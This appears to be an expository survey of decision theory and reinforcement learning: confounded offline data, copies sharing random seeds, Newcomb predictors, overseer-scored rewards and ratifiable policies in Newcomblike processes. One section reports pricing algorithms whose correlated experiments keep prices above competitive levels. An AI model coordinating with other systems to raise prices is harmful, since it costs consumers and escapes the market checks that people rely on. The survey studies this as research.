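In the second casino, the observed win rates are 40% on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but when gamblers are assigned machines at random, the rates are 35% and 37.5%. Following either ranking would put half the gamblers on the machine that is worse for them. Those drawn to machine 1 would win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 60% on machine 2. Those drawn to machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2. A gambler who knows just the overall rates would choose machine 1 if she follows EDT and machine 2 if she follows CDT. If she also knows which machine she is drawn to, and her final choice depends on nothing else that is hidden, she would choose the other machine under either theory.

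### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is a standard philosophical example of a hidden cause. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent who enjoys smoking will smoke if she follows CDT, since abstaining won't remove the lesion. If she follows EDT, she will supposedly abstain, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion.

Suppose, in a version that a learner could face, that half the population has the lesion, which makes them ill and lowers their utility by 10 a day. Smoking adds 1 to utility on any day. People with the lesion smoke on 80% of days and people without it on 20%. The average utility per day is then as follows.

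| Record | Days with smoking | Days without |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the lesion | −9 | −10 |
| One person without it | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone's days pooled | −7 | −2 |
| Mean of the individual averages | −4 | −5 |

Across the population, 80% of smoking days belong to people with the lesion, so smoking appears worse by 5. But within one person's record the lesion is the same every day, so it can't be correlated with anything. Smoking is better by 1 in each person's own averages, whether or not she has the lesion and however her habits have changed. A learner in her position would therefore learn to smoke, as CDT recommends. The last row of the table gives the interventional values for someone who doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Averaging person by person recovers these values for the same reason that averaging period by period did in the Newcomb record.

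The result depends on the lesion being constant. If it flared up on half of all days and caused both the craving and the illness on those days, one person's record could show the same −7 and −2 as the pooled data. The result also depends on the illness appearing in the record. If cancer develops only at the end of life, a living smoker's averages include only the pleasure. They still rank the actions correctly, but only because smoking is harmless in the story. A learner with the same record in the real world, where smoking is harmful, would also smoke and would be wrong to do so.

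An evidential decision theorist with a long history may make the same choice, because her past behaviour can already provide most of the evidence about the lesion that today's choice could. Suppose she knows the population figures and has recorded only which days she smoked. Each day of smoking multiplies her odds of having the lesion by four, and each day without smoking divides them by four. Smoking today is worth 1 to her, so if only today's utility counts, smoking has the higher conditional value when it raises her probability of having the lesion by less than 0.1 compared with abstaining. If she has smoked on two more days than she has abstained, the difference is still 0.18 and she abstains. If she has smoked on three more, it is 0.05 and she smokes. She also smokes if she has abstained on three more days than she has smoked.

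This calculation assumes that the lesion still influences today's choice as it did the earlier ones, which is doubtful if she now chooses by calculation. *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, an online discussion, raises the related problem that if the lesion interferes with reasoning, an agent may be unable to carry out some strategies, which makes the question of what it should do ill defined. One participant asks why the agents can't just check whether they enjoy smoking. Another replies that in some versions of the problem they can, and that there seems to be no consensus on what the scenario actually is.

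### The tickle defence

If the lesion leads people to smoke by producing a craving, a person who notices the craving already has the evidence about the lesion that smoking would give her. Among people with equally strong cravings, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than abstainers. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should smoke if she wants to. This argument is the "tickle defence" of EDT. She takes her craving into account before deciding, just as a gambler can take note of her instinct before choosing a machine.

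*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) examines a more general form of the defence. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows these, her choice provides no further evidence about the cause, even if she feels no craving. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, held that the agent has this knowledge at the end of deliberation, when she knows the preferences she is about to act on.

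Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never make the agent certain of what she will do. In his model, her probability q of two-boxing rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility and falls while one-boxing does. Her choice provides less evidence about the opaque box as she becomes more certain of it. For example, suppose the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. One-boxing might raise the probability that the opaque box is full by 3.2q(1 − q), compared with two-boxing. This gap is 0.8 when she is undecided and zero when she is certain. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility when the gap is more than 1/2, which requires q to be between about 0.19 and 0.81. An agent who starts below 0.81 therefore ends up at 0.19, where she is likely to take one box but not certain to. Only an agent who starts above 0.81 becomes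 certain that she will take both.

Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop thinking while she could still learn something about the box from her choice. In his model, reflection keeps reducing the gap, however likely she is to choose either action. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but once the gap falls below 1/2, two-boxing becomes more attractive, and she ends up certain to take both boxes. This result doesn't depend on the exact speed of either process, but it assumes that self-knowledge eventually removes most of the correlation, which is a large part of what the defence needed to establish.

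Huttegger accepts that this assumption can fail. An agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she could discover by reflection. Her choice would then remain evidence about what is in the box, and she might take only that box. Huttegger says such an agent lacks "integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses influences her choice. David Lewis had similarly objected that the original defence works for fully rational agents who know their own minds, but that decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that a comparison of EDT and CDT should consider the best version of each.

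Integrity closely resembles the premise about recorded causes, but a learner can satisfy that premise without any self-knowledge. A smoker has to notice her craving before she can take it into account, whereas a program has no such hidden influence to account for if its choice rule reads only the recorded state, its estimates and a private random number. Conversely, if a program's actions depend on an unrecorded signal, its averages will be biased even if it could describe its decision rule perfectly, unless it uses that knowledge when it calculates them.

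### Learning from other agents' records

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of data and can't try actions. Another agent usually produced the data and may have seen things the program can't. In an example that Schulte and Poupart adapt from earlier work, a program learns to drive from drone footage. The human drivers brake partly because they see the tail light of the car ahead, which the drone doesn't record. Braking therefore coincides with danger, and a program that compares outcomes might conclude that braking causes accidents. A program that drives the car and sees the tail lights itself doesn't have this problem.

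Doctors' records can mislead in the opposite direction. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine physicians who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy patients, who are better nourished and would recover without it. The records then make the drug look more effective than it is.

More data doesn't remove this error. As the number of recorded games grows, the coach's estimate converges to 1/2, but the value of ordering a shot is 1/4. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general case. The earlier agent's choices depend on the recorded context and a hidden variable, but the new policy can use only the context. Evaluating the new policy therefore requires the interventional distribution, which can differ from the observed relationship between actions and rewards.

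When actions also affect later states, the program may misjudge those effects too. In the diagrams in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020), a hidden variable influences both the logged action and the next state. The states that followed an action in the log are then a poor guide to what will follow when the new policy takes that action.

A coach who follows EDT wouldn't use the logged averages either. Those averages are conditional on a player's decision to shoot, while the coach conditions on his own decision to order a shot. If he can't see the player's health, his order is no evidence about it, so he values the shot at 1/4, as he would under CDT. A program that treats another agent's logged actions as its own therefore follows neither EDT nor CDT.

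If someone did record the hidden cause, the program can correct for it. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, give the standard formula

P(R | do(a)) = Σ P(R | a, z) P(z)

where R is the reward and the sum runs over the values z of its other causes. For close-range shots, this gives 1/2 × 1/2 for a healthy player plus 1/2 × 0 for an injured one, or 1/4. But the coach couldn't obtain the zero from his files, because injured players in the example never shoot. He would have to know it some other way or order an injured player to try.

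When nobody recorded the hidden cause, the program needs another source of information. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an "instrument", a variable that influences the action and affects the outcome only through that action. For instance, if a coach tossed a coin before each game to decide whether to encourage shooting, he could compare the goals scored after heads and after tails. The toss is unrelated to the players' health, so any difference in goals must come from the change in shooting.

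Another agent's data can also be free of hidden causes. Schulte and Poupart cite the Go program AlphaGo, whose training began with games between human masters. Both players in Go see the whole board, so a learner studying a recorded game sees the same position as the player who chose the move. But the board doesn't show how strong the players are. Strong players may choose certain moves more often than weak ones and also play better afterwards. The win rate after such a move then partly reflects the strength of the players who tend to choose it, much as the average for "near" depended on whether the careful or the careless policy had chosen it.

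## Predictors, copies and overseers that respond to the sampled action

The argument that a learner's actions carry no evidence about its surroundings relied on the learner's randomness being private. That premise fails if a copy of the learner uses the same random numbers, or if a predictor can see them in advance. The learner's actions are then correlated with things they don't cause, and its averages reflect that correlation even if its policy never changes.

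### Copies that share a seed

Most programs get their randomness from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. Two copies with the same seed produce the same sequence. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means giving up 1 so that the other gets 2. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 2.

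In each round, the copies use the same random number with probability c and separate numbers otherwise. Both follow a policy that cooperates with probability p. When one copy cooperates, the other also cooperates with probability c + (1 − c)p. When one defects, the other cooperates with probability (1 − c)p. The expected rewards are therefore

cooperate: 2[c + (1 − c)p] − 1

defect: 2(1 − c)p

and the first minus the second is 2c − 1.

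| Chance of a shared number | Cooperate (p = 0.9) | Defect (p = 0.9) | Cooperate (p = 0.1) | Defect (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c = 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| c = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A learner's averages converge to these values under a fixed policy, so it learns to cooperate if c is above 1/2. An agent who follows CDT defects at every c, because cooperating lowers her own utility by 1 and has no effect on the other copy. An agent who follows EDT and knows p and c computes the same values as the learner. Here Taylor's expression, E[U | a, π], gives the EDT verdict even if the agent is certain of its policy.

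The threshold of 1/2 also applied earlier to ρ, the share of an action's variance due to the agent's ignorance of its own policy. Both c and ρ measure how strongly one copy's action is correlated with the other's, but ρ shrinks as an agent learns about itself, whereas experience never reduces c. The learner also doesn't cycle between actions as it did in the Newcomb bandit, because a change in p never alters which action looks better. With the prison terms used earlier, p does matter. Silence has the higher average if c is above 0.23 when p = 0.9, but only if c is above 0.41 when p = 0.1. If c is between those values, a learner that already takes one action most of the time, whether silence or confession, continues to do so.

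In the dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, each copy's average reward is p, whatever c is. Copies that always cooperated would therefore earn 1 per round even with entirely separate random numbers. Sharing random numbers does affect which action the copies learn, and they learn to defect if c is below 1/2.

The calculation assumes that both copies have the same policy. If they keep separate tables of estimates, rounds with separate random numbers give them different experiences, and their policies can diverge. Suppose one copy favours cooperation and the other defection, and a random number determines when each copy explores by taking the action it doesn't favour. If they share that number, they explore at the same time, so one cooperates exactly when the other defects. The expected reward for defection is then 1 + 2c higher than for cooperation, for both copies. Sharing the number therefore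 discourages cooperation, and encourages it again only once the copies favour the same action.

### Is synchronisation contrived?

Taylor used the extreme case, c = 1, in her own example, a tragedy of the commons in which many agents share a resource and each gains by overusing it. She argued that if the learners always take the same action, even when exploring, they can notice that they expect less after defecting than after cooperating.

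This works if enough of the players are synchronised. Suppose 100 players can each pay 1 to add 2 to a fund, which they divide equally. A player who contributes alone gets back 0.02. If k players always act alike, each of them gets back 0.02k when they contribute, so contributing has the higher average payoff only if k is more than 50. A learner synchronised with ten others averages 0.78 less when it contributes, so it will learn not to contribute.

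Taylor's critic objected that the synchronisation was contrived, since people's learning isn't synchronised and they often do overuse shared resources. Taylor then offered an example that doesn't need synchronisation. Each of 100 bureaucrats in a chain can falsify a company's accounts, and none knows how many came before her. A bureaucrat who thinks her predecessors reason as she does will take her own falsification as evidence that the accounts she inherited are already false. Taylor acknowledged that a model-free learner can't reason this way and would need artificial synchronisation. The critic found the bureaucrats' ignorance of their place in the chain just as contrived.

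The objection has less force for software. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that successful software normally exists in many copies, though today's copies may interact only in rigid, pre-programmed ways. But copying a program doesn't synchronise its random choices unless the copies also start from the same seed. Even then, the copies lose synchronisation if one of them draws an extra random number.

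Sharing a seed can also make a profitable policy impossible. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses a predictor who simulates a copy of an agent, then lets the agent pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. Suppose each box contains $3 unless the simulated copy chose it. If the agent and the copy randomise separately, picking a box by coin toss earns an average of $0.50. If they share the coin toss, the chosen box is always empty, and the best policy is to decline. An agent who follows CDT still wants to buy, because whatever she believes about the copy, at least one box is no more than 50% likely to be empty. A learner that shares its coin toss with the simulation loses $1 on every purchase, so it soon learns from its average payoffs to stop buying.

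### Three predictors for Newcomb's problem

A learner's behavior depends on what information its predictor has. A predictor who simulates the agent is in much the same position as a copy. If the simulation includes the agent's random numbers, the predictor can foresee each action, including exploratory ones. Otherwise, it can work out only the policy. A predictor with no access to the program could still learn from the agent's past choices.

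Suppose first that the predictor foresees the actual action with accuracy α, and the boxes again hold 10 and 5. One-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10(1 − α), so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.75. With £1,000,000 and £1,000, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Bell and colleagues identify this version as an ordinary MDP, so the standard convergence theorems apply, and a learner that keeps exploring learns to one-box when α is above the threshold.

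An MDP can represent this problem because it describes only what happens when the agent itself chooses. In the MDP the action appears to produce the reward, although in the story the money is already in the box. If an experimenter overrode the choice after the predictor had filled the box, the rewards would no longer fit the model. A learner never collects data of that kind, so its averages can't distinguish an action that fills the box from one that the predictor foresaw.

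If the predictor knows only the policy, two-boxing earns 5 more under every policy, and the learner discovers this by exploring. If the predictor also sees the learner's random number with probability c, and otherwise fills the box with probability p, one-boxing earns 10c − 5 more than two-boxing. The learner therefore one-boxes if c is above 1/2, just as it cooperated with its copy.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent against a predictor that reads the policy imperfectly. The boxes held 10 and 1. The agent always chose the best policy, which was to one-box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. It already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, and it compared whole policies, so the experiment involved no learning. A learner that averaged the rewards for each action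 would find two-boxing better by 1 under any fixed policy, however accurate the predictor. Aryal and colleagues also state that an EDT agent would one-box here. That is true if the agent is sufficiently uncertain about its own policy, but it would two-box if it knew its policy.

The remaining predictor learns from past play. In the simplest case, it predicts that the agent will repeat its previous action. One-boxing then lowers the reward in the current round by 5 and raises it in the next by 10, so it is worth doing if γ is above 0.5. If the learner's state includes its previous action, the problem is again an MDP, and Q-learning finds the best policy. If the predictor has a longer memory, γ has to be higher. For example, it has to be above about 0.984 if the box is full with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last 100 rounds.

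| What the predictor responds to | Value of one-boxing minus two-boxing | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| The action, with accuracy α | 20α − 15 | one-boxes if α > 0.75 |
| The policy only | −5 | cannot settle on one-boxing |
| The previous action, which the learner remembers | 10γ − 5 | one-boxes if γ > 0.5 |

Q-learning and SARSA cannot credit one-boxing with filling the next box if the learner has no memory of its previous action, even if it is patient. They store only one value per action, and under a fixed policy the part of the target that stands for future rewards is on average the same after either action. Monte Carlo averaging can give one-boxing this credit because its target includes the next round's reward.

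The test by Krueger and colleagues has this structure with γ set to 0. In it, a learner plays against its own previous choice and sometimes cooperates because it tends to repeat its actions. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which reprints plots of the experiment, counts two cooperative runs out of five, not three. On either count, the result varied from run to run.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel and moves them between copies of the environment, so that each learner's reward depends on what a different learner did there before. A learner's tendency to repeat its actions then no longer links its current action to its current reward. With context swapping, Q-learning defected, as a learner with γ = 0 should.

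### Does every reinforcement learner one-box?

Bell and colleagues prove that the usual kind of learner cannot settle on one-boxing in their version of Newcomb's problem. In a 2019 online discussion, by contrast, one participant claimed that any reinforcement learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will converge to one-boxing, simply because one-boxing gets it the money. Another agreed, and thought that model-free learners adopt the EDT policy in most or all situations.

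The two sides have different predictors in mind. The claim holds if the predictor predicts individual actions accurately enough. It also holds for a predictor that learns from past play, provided the agent is patient and can connect its choices with later rewards. It fails if the predictor responds only to the policy. The participant who made the claim later said much the same, noting that a perfect predictor requires either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits, and that an agent will converge to two-boxing if the predictor analyses its source code but ignores its choices.

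The participants still disagreed about a case where the predictor learns from past play, but the rounds are so far apart that the agent cares little about the next one. The first participant held that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a larger one later. Another replied that the agent could still regret not being the sort of agent that predictably one-boxes, especially if the predictor could work out its choice before the first round. But such a predictor would no longer be relying only on past play.

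How realistic each predictor is depends on what others can find out about the learner. Bell and colleagues consider the policy version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, while anyone who knows its source code can predict the probabilities. That is plausible when the seed is secret or comes from a physical source of randomness. But someone who runs the program on their own computer may also have the seed, and can then predict the action itself.

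### An experiment with repair robots

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) tests standard learners on both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's scenario, two underwater robots each face a leaking oil well and can't communicate. Repairing a leak is the cooperative action. The table shows one robot's payoff, including damage to the robot and the cost of spilled oil.

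| | Other repairs | Other does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Do not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

In the Newcomb version, a prediction replaces the other robot's choice and matches the learner's action with probability α. Repairing is worth −4,000 + 2,000α on average and not repairing is worth −1,000 − 2,000α, so the two are equal at α = 0.75. A SARSA learner (step size 0.1, exploration rate 0.1, discount factor 0.9) faced the problem 10,000 times, and Meyer and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. They also tested a learner that kept plain averages.

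SARSA learned not to repair at low accuracies and to repair at high ones. Near 0.75, it chose more or less at random. The plain averages followed the expected-utility solution more closely. SARSA's constant step size probably explains much of this difference. At an accuracy of 0.8, repairing is better by only 200, while the randomness of the rewards alone gives each SARSA estimate a standard deviation of nearly 200.

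In the prisoner's dilemma version, the other player repaired with a fixed probability, whatever the learner did. Not repairing is then better by 1,000 at every probability, and both learners chose it. When Meyer and colleagues instead rewarded each learner with the sum of the two players' payoffs, repairing became better by 1,000, and both learned to repair.

With individual payoffs and the same table of numbers, the learners repaired against an accurate predictor but not against another player. The only difference that mattered was whether the other column's probability depended on their action. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning leads to the maximum-expected-utility solution in both problems. This is right for the problems they simulated, but their predictor was equally accurate for every action, including exploratory ones. They therefore tested a predictor of the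 action, and their result doesn't show that learners one-box when a predictor has access only to the policy.

### Learners that experiment together

Separate learners can run the same experiments at the same time without a shared seed, because some algorithms explore without random numbers. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus to each action's average reward, which is larger for actions it has tried less often, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose two UCB learners play the dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, and both try cooperation first and defection second. They receive the same rewards, so they keep making the same choices, including when they try defection again. Cooperation always earns 1 and defection always earns 0, so each learner gets the same record as it would with a copy with c = 1. If the rewards included independent noise, the learners' records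 would differ and their choices could too.

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the result of a 2021 pricing model by Hansen, Misra and Pai to such coincidences. In that model, coordinated experiments by learners using UCB keep prices above the competitive level.

A simple market shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells

10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price).

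Each firm makes small changes to its price, observes its sales and sets whatever price looks most profitable, without taking its rival's price into account. If the rival's changes are unrelated to its own, a firm finds that it loses 2 sales when it raises its price by 1. If the rival always makes the same change at the same time, the firm loses only 1 sale, because customers who would have switched to a cheaper rival now have no reason to. In general, if the two firms' changes are equally large and have correlation r, the estimated loss is 2 − r, and the firms settle on a price of 10/(3 − r).

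| Correlation between the firms' experiments | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |

The price of 3.33 is the Nash equilibrium, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge 5. Each firm's estimate of its lost sales is accurate as a conditional expectation, since it matches what happened when the firm raised its price. It is wrong only as an estimate of what would happen if the firm raised its price and its rival did not.

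*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites two more models in which independent price changes alone lead to the Nash equilibrium. High prices require correlated experimentation in Light and Wang's model, and require firms to imitate each other's prices in the model by Yang and colleagues. By contrast, the paper finds simple programs that estimate demand and then choose the best price can systematically set higher prices without learned threats or punishments. Correlated experiments are therefore one of several routes to high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cautions against equating high prices with collusion in the narrow sense, which requires several firms' behaviour to sustain those prices jointly.

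Banchio and Mantegazza's own learners explore independently, but they tend to switch between investing and keeping their money at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", and their formulas can be used to calculate how much correlation it creates. One example has a pool that grows by a factor of 1.8, an exploration rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0, and starting estimates that lead to cooperation. In the continuous-time approximation, both players then favour investing about 99% of the time, and their estimates for both actions settle at 3.51.

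| | Invest | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| While both favour investing | 3.51 | 3.71 |
| While both favour keeping | 1.89 | 2.09 |
| Estimate the learners hold | 3.51 | 3.51 |

Keeping earns 0.2 more than investing in both situations. But about 12% of a player's experience of keeping comes from the brief periods when both players favour keeping, while almost none of its experience of investing does. Over the whole record, the other player invests in about 95% of the rounds in which this player invests and 84% of those in which this player keeps, a difference of 1/9. If the players shared a random number with probability c, investing and keeping would also break even in this game at c = 1/9. The learners' switching therefore produces exactly the correlation needed to make the two actions look equally good.

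This answers part of the objection that synchronisation is contrived, since nobody arranged for these learners to act alike. But the correlation depends on how they learn, and it disappears when all estimates update at the same speed. The analysis also assumes that both players explore at the same rate. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) simulates players with different rates.

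### When an overseer calculates the reward

Rewards can also come from an overseer instead of directly from the environment. The overseer is a person or program that scores each action by estimating how much utility it achieved. Oesterheld studied which decision theory an agent follows when it is rewarded this way. The agent uses either EDT or CDT to choose the action with the highest expected score. The overseer also computes an expectation, either by conditioning on the action, as EDT does, or by treating it as an intervention, as CDT does.

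The answer depends on what the overseer sees. In one version of Newcomb's problem, she sees how much money the agent received and then scores the agent. Once she knows the amount, the action gives her no further information about the utility achieved, so both of her formulas give the same score. The agent's own decision theory then determines what it does.

In another version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, because the money is invested out of sight. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and the boxes hold £1,000,000 and £1,000. An overseer who conditions on the action scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. An overseer who treats the action as an intervention assigns the same probability to a full box in both cases, so she scores two-boxing higher by 1,000. The agent can affect its score only through its action,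 so under both EDT and CDT it should take the action the overseer scores higher. The overseer's decision theory therefore determines which action the agent should take.

Oesterheld proves this for all combinations of the two theories. When agent and overseer both use EDT, for example, the agent values action a at

E[R | a] = E[ E[U | a, O] | a ] = E[U | a]

where R is the score and O is whatever else the overseer observes. The second step is the law of total expectation: on average, further evidence doesn't move an expectation in either direction.

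His analysis assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which decision theory describes existing learning algorithms. It extends easily to a learner when the overseer sees only the action and scores it by a fixed rule. The problem is then an ordinary bandit, because each action's expected score stays the same. The learner's average score for each action converges to the overseer's expected utility for that action, so the learner acquires her decision theory. This happens even if her beliefs about the predictor are wrong, because the learner records only her scores and not what is actually in the box.

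However, the overseer's beliefs may change. Suppose the predictor responds only to the policy, the policy stays the same, and the overseer follows EDT. If she starts with no idea how often the agent one-boxes, her scores will shift in the same way as the values of an agent observing itself did. They will favour one-boxing at first and two-boxing after about a thousand choices.

After the agent has acted, an overseer who accepts CDT agrees with an evidential decision theorist that one-boxers probably received the million, so the most accurate estimate of the utility achieved is E[U | a]. If she uses that estimate as the score, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to two-box, she has to give scores that she knows are inaccurate estimates of what it achieved.

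Oesterheld suggests that if designers want a learner to follow the overseer's decision theory, the overseer should score each action before she makes new observations of the world. These scores will be less accurate, which may slow learning. If she sees the payoff first, the learner's averages again depend on how its actions are correlated with the contents of the box, and therefore on which predictor it faces.

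## Rewards that depend on the policy

An MDP can't represent a predictor who responds to the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues define a more general model, the Newcomblike decision process (NDP), and study how ordinary value-based learners behave in it.

### Newcomblike decision processes

An NDP differs from an MDP only in that the rules for the reward and the next state may also depend on the agent's whole policy. The expected reward is then r(s, a, π) instead of r(s, a). This expected reward is defined even for actions that π never takes.

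Bell and colleagues treat Newcomb's problem as a simple model of their self-driving car, whose usual behaviour affects how other drivers treat it. Two-boxing corresponds to letting another driver cut in, which avoids all risk and is better by 5 on any one occasion. One-boxing corresponds to holding the lane, and a policy of always doing so is worth 10 because drivers who know about it stop trying to cut in. Recommendation systems create a similar problem. Someone may want to watch a cat video but skip it because she knows that watching it will make the system show her many more. Bell and colleagues think that most real environments depend only partly on the policy, since most of what surrounds a car responds just to its actions.

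Many of the paper's results assume that the NDP is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. The paper describes this assumption as realistic in many cases. Someone with a program's source code may still be unable to calculate its exact action probabilities, but can estimate them by running it many times, and such estimates change smoothly with the policy. A continuous NDP always has an optimal policy, one with the highest V(π).

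In an MDP, an optimal policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. In every state, the value of following the policy equals the highest action value:

v_π(s) = max q_π(s,a), the maximum over actions a.

Q-learning's update rule comes from this equation, but the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem violates it. If the opaque box can hold 10 and the other box holds 5, always one-boxing earns 10. Under that policy, one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 15, so the equation would require 10 to equal 15. Under a policy of always two-boxing, one-boxing is worth 0 and two-boxing is worth 5, so that policy satisfies the equation even though it earns less. The equation compares actions while holding the environment fixed, but an agent that switched to two-boxing to collect the 15 would find the opaque box empty, because its policy would have changed.

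### Ratifiable policies

The policies that satisfy the equation resemble what philosophers call ratifiable choices. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Richard Jeffrey with bringing this idea into the theory of individual choice and describes it as an equilibrium concept. Jeffrey advised choosing what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen".

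*A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) formally defines an act as ratifiable if, given that the agent has chosen it, no other act has a higher expected utility. The agent first treats her choice as evidence about the state of the world, as in EDT. She then asks what each act would yield in the states that this evidence makes likely, as in CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is probably full if she has chosen one box and probably empty if she has chosen both. Taking both boxes yields more in either case, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

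This definition requires a distinction between choosing an act and performing it. An NDP already contains one, because the policy can play the part of the choice and the sampled action the part of the act. Bell and colleagues define two versions of ratifiability:

- A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest action value under that policy.
- A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same action value. Actions it never takes may be better.

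Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action in each state. In Newcomb's problem, this includes always one-boxing, but the only strongly ratifiable policy is always two-boxing.

Some problems have several strongly ratifiable policies. For example, in a coordination game, two players each choose a or b. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose the other player samples separately from the agent's policy, which chooses a with probability p. Then a has an expected reward of 2p and b has an expected reward of 1 − p.

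| Strongly ratifiable policy | Value of a | Value of b | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A learner that chooses a less than a third of the time will observe a higher average reward from b. Occasional exploration therefore reinforces its preference for b, and it can settle on a policy with half the value of the best one.

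### What a learner can converge to

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues is that, under two conditions, a learner's policy can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often.

- The learner is greedy in the limit. Here this means that, for any fixed margin, the probability of taking an action whose estimate is below the highest by more than that margin tends to zero. The learner may therefore keep mixing actions whose estimates become equal.
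- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges to π, its estimates converge to q_π.

To prove this, suppose the policy converges to π, and some action is worse than the best one under π by an amount d. Because the estimates are accurate in the limit, that action's estimate is eventually at least d/2 below the highest. The learner is greedy in the limit, so its probability of taking that action tends to zero, which means π never takes it.

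Bell and colleagues also prove that tabular Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA have accurate estimates in any continuous NDP if the policy converges. The learner must be greedy in the limit and try every action in every state infinitely often, with step sizes that satisfy the usual conditions. The proof extends the contraction argument for MDPs. The expected error of each target is at most γ times the largest error in the table, plus a disturbance. Part of the disturbance comes from the difference between the current environment and the one the limiting policy produces, and continuity makes this part vanish as the policy converges. SARSA's disturbance also includes its shortfall from exploration, which vanishes as the learner becomes greedy. Q-learning needs the greedy condition because its estimates could otherwise converge to the values of optimal later behaviour, as in the junction example,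 instead of the values of the policy the learner follows.

Taylor's claim is therefore true of these learners in a continuous NDP if the policy converges. Their estimates then converge to E[U | a, π], where π is the limiting policy.

Every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy, so at least one possible limit always exists. To prove this, Bell and colleagues freeze the environment as it is under any policy π, which produces an ordinary MDP, and consider the set of policies that are optimal in that MDP. If π is in this set, it is strongly ratifiable. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Taylor used for her conditional oracles, guarantees that some policy is in its own set.

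Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Halpern describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in either a red or a blue box, whichever he expects the agent not to choose. Choosing each with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. If he instead puts the money in the red box whenever he expects the agent to randomise, no policy is ratifiable. An agent who chooses either box for certain should have chosen the other, and one who randomises should have chosen red for certain. The agent can still come close by choosing red with probability 0.999, which earns her $999 on average, $1 less than the red box contains. A fixed charge for randomising can also remove every ratifiable option. Continuity excludes both cases, because each involves a sudden change when the agent begins to randomise.

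If a learner may stop trying some actions, Bell and colleagues show that the limit of its policy only has to be weakly ratifiable. For example, a learner in Newcomb's problem might start with both estimates at 0 and always take the action with the higher estimate, breaking the first tie in favour of one-boxing. It receives 10 and never tries two-boxing. It has the optimal policy, but only because it hasn't discovered that two-boxing would have given it 15. If it had broken the tie the other way, it would have kept two-boxing and received 5 each time.

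### Accurate estimates and poor policies

The difference between a ratifiable policy and an optimal one can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where p is the probability of the first:

reward of the first action = 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

reward of the second action = −100(p − 1/2)²

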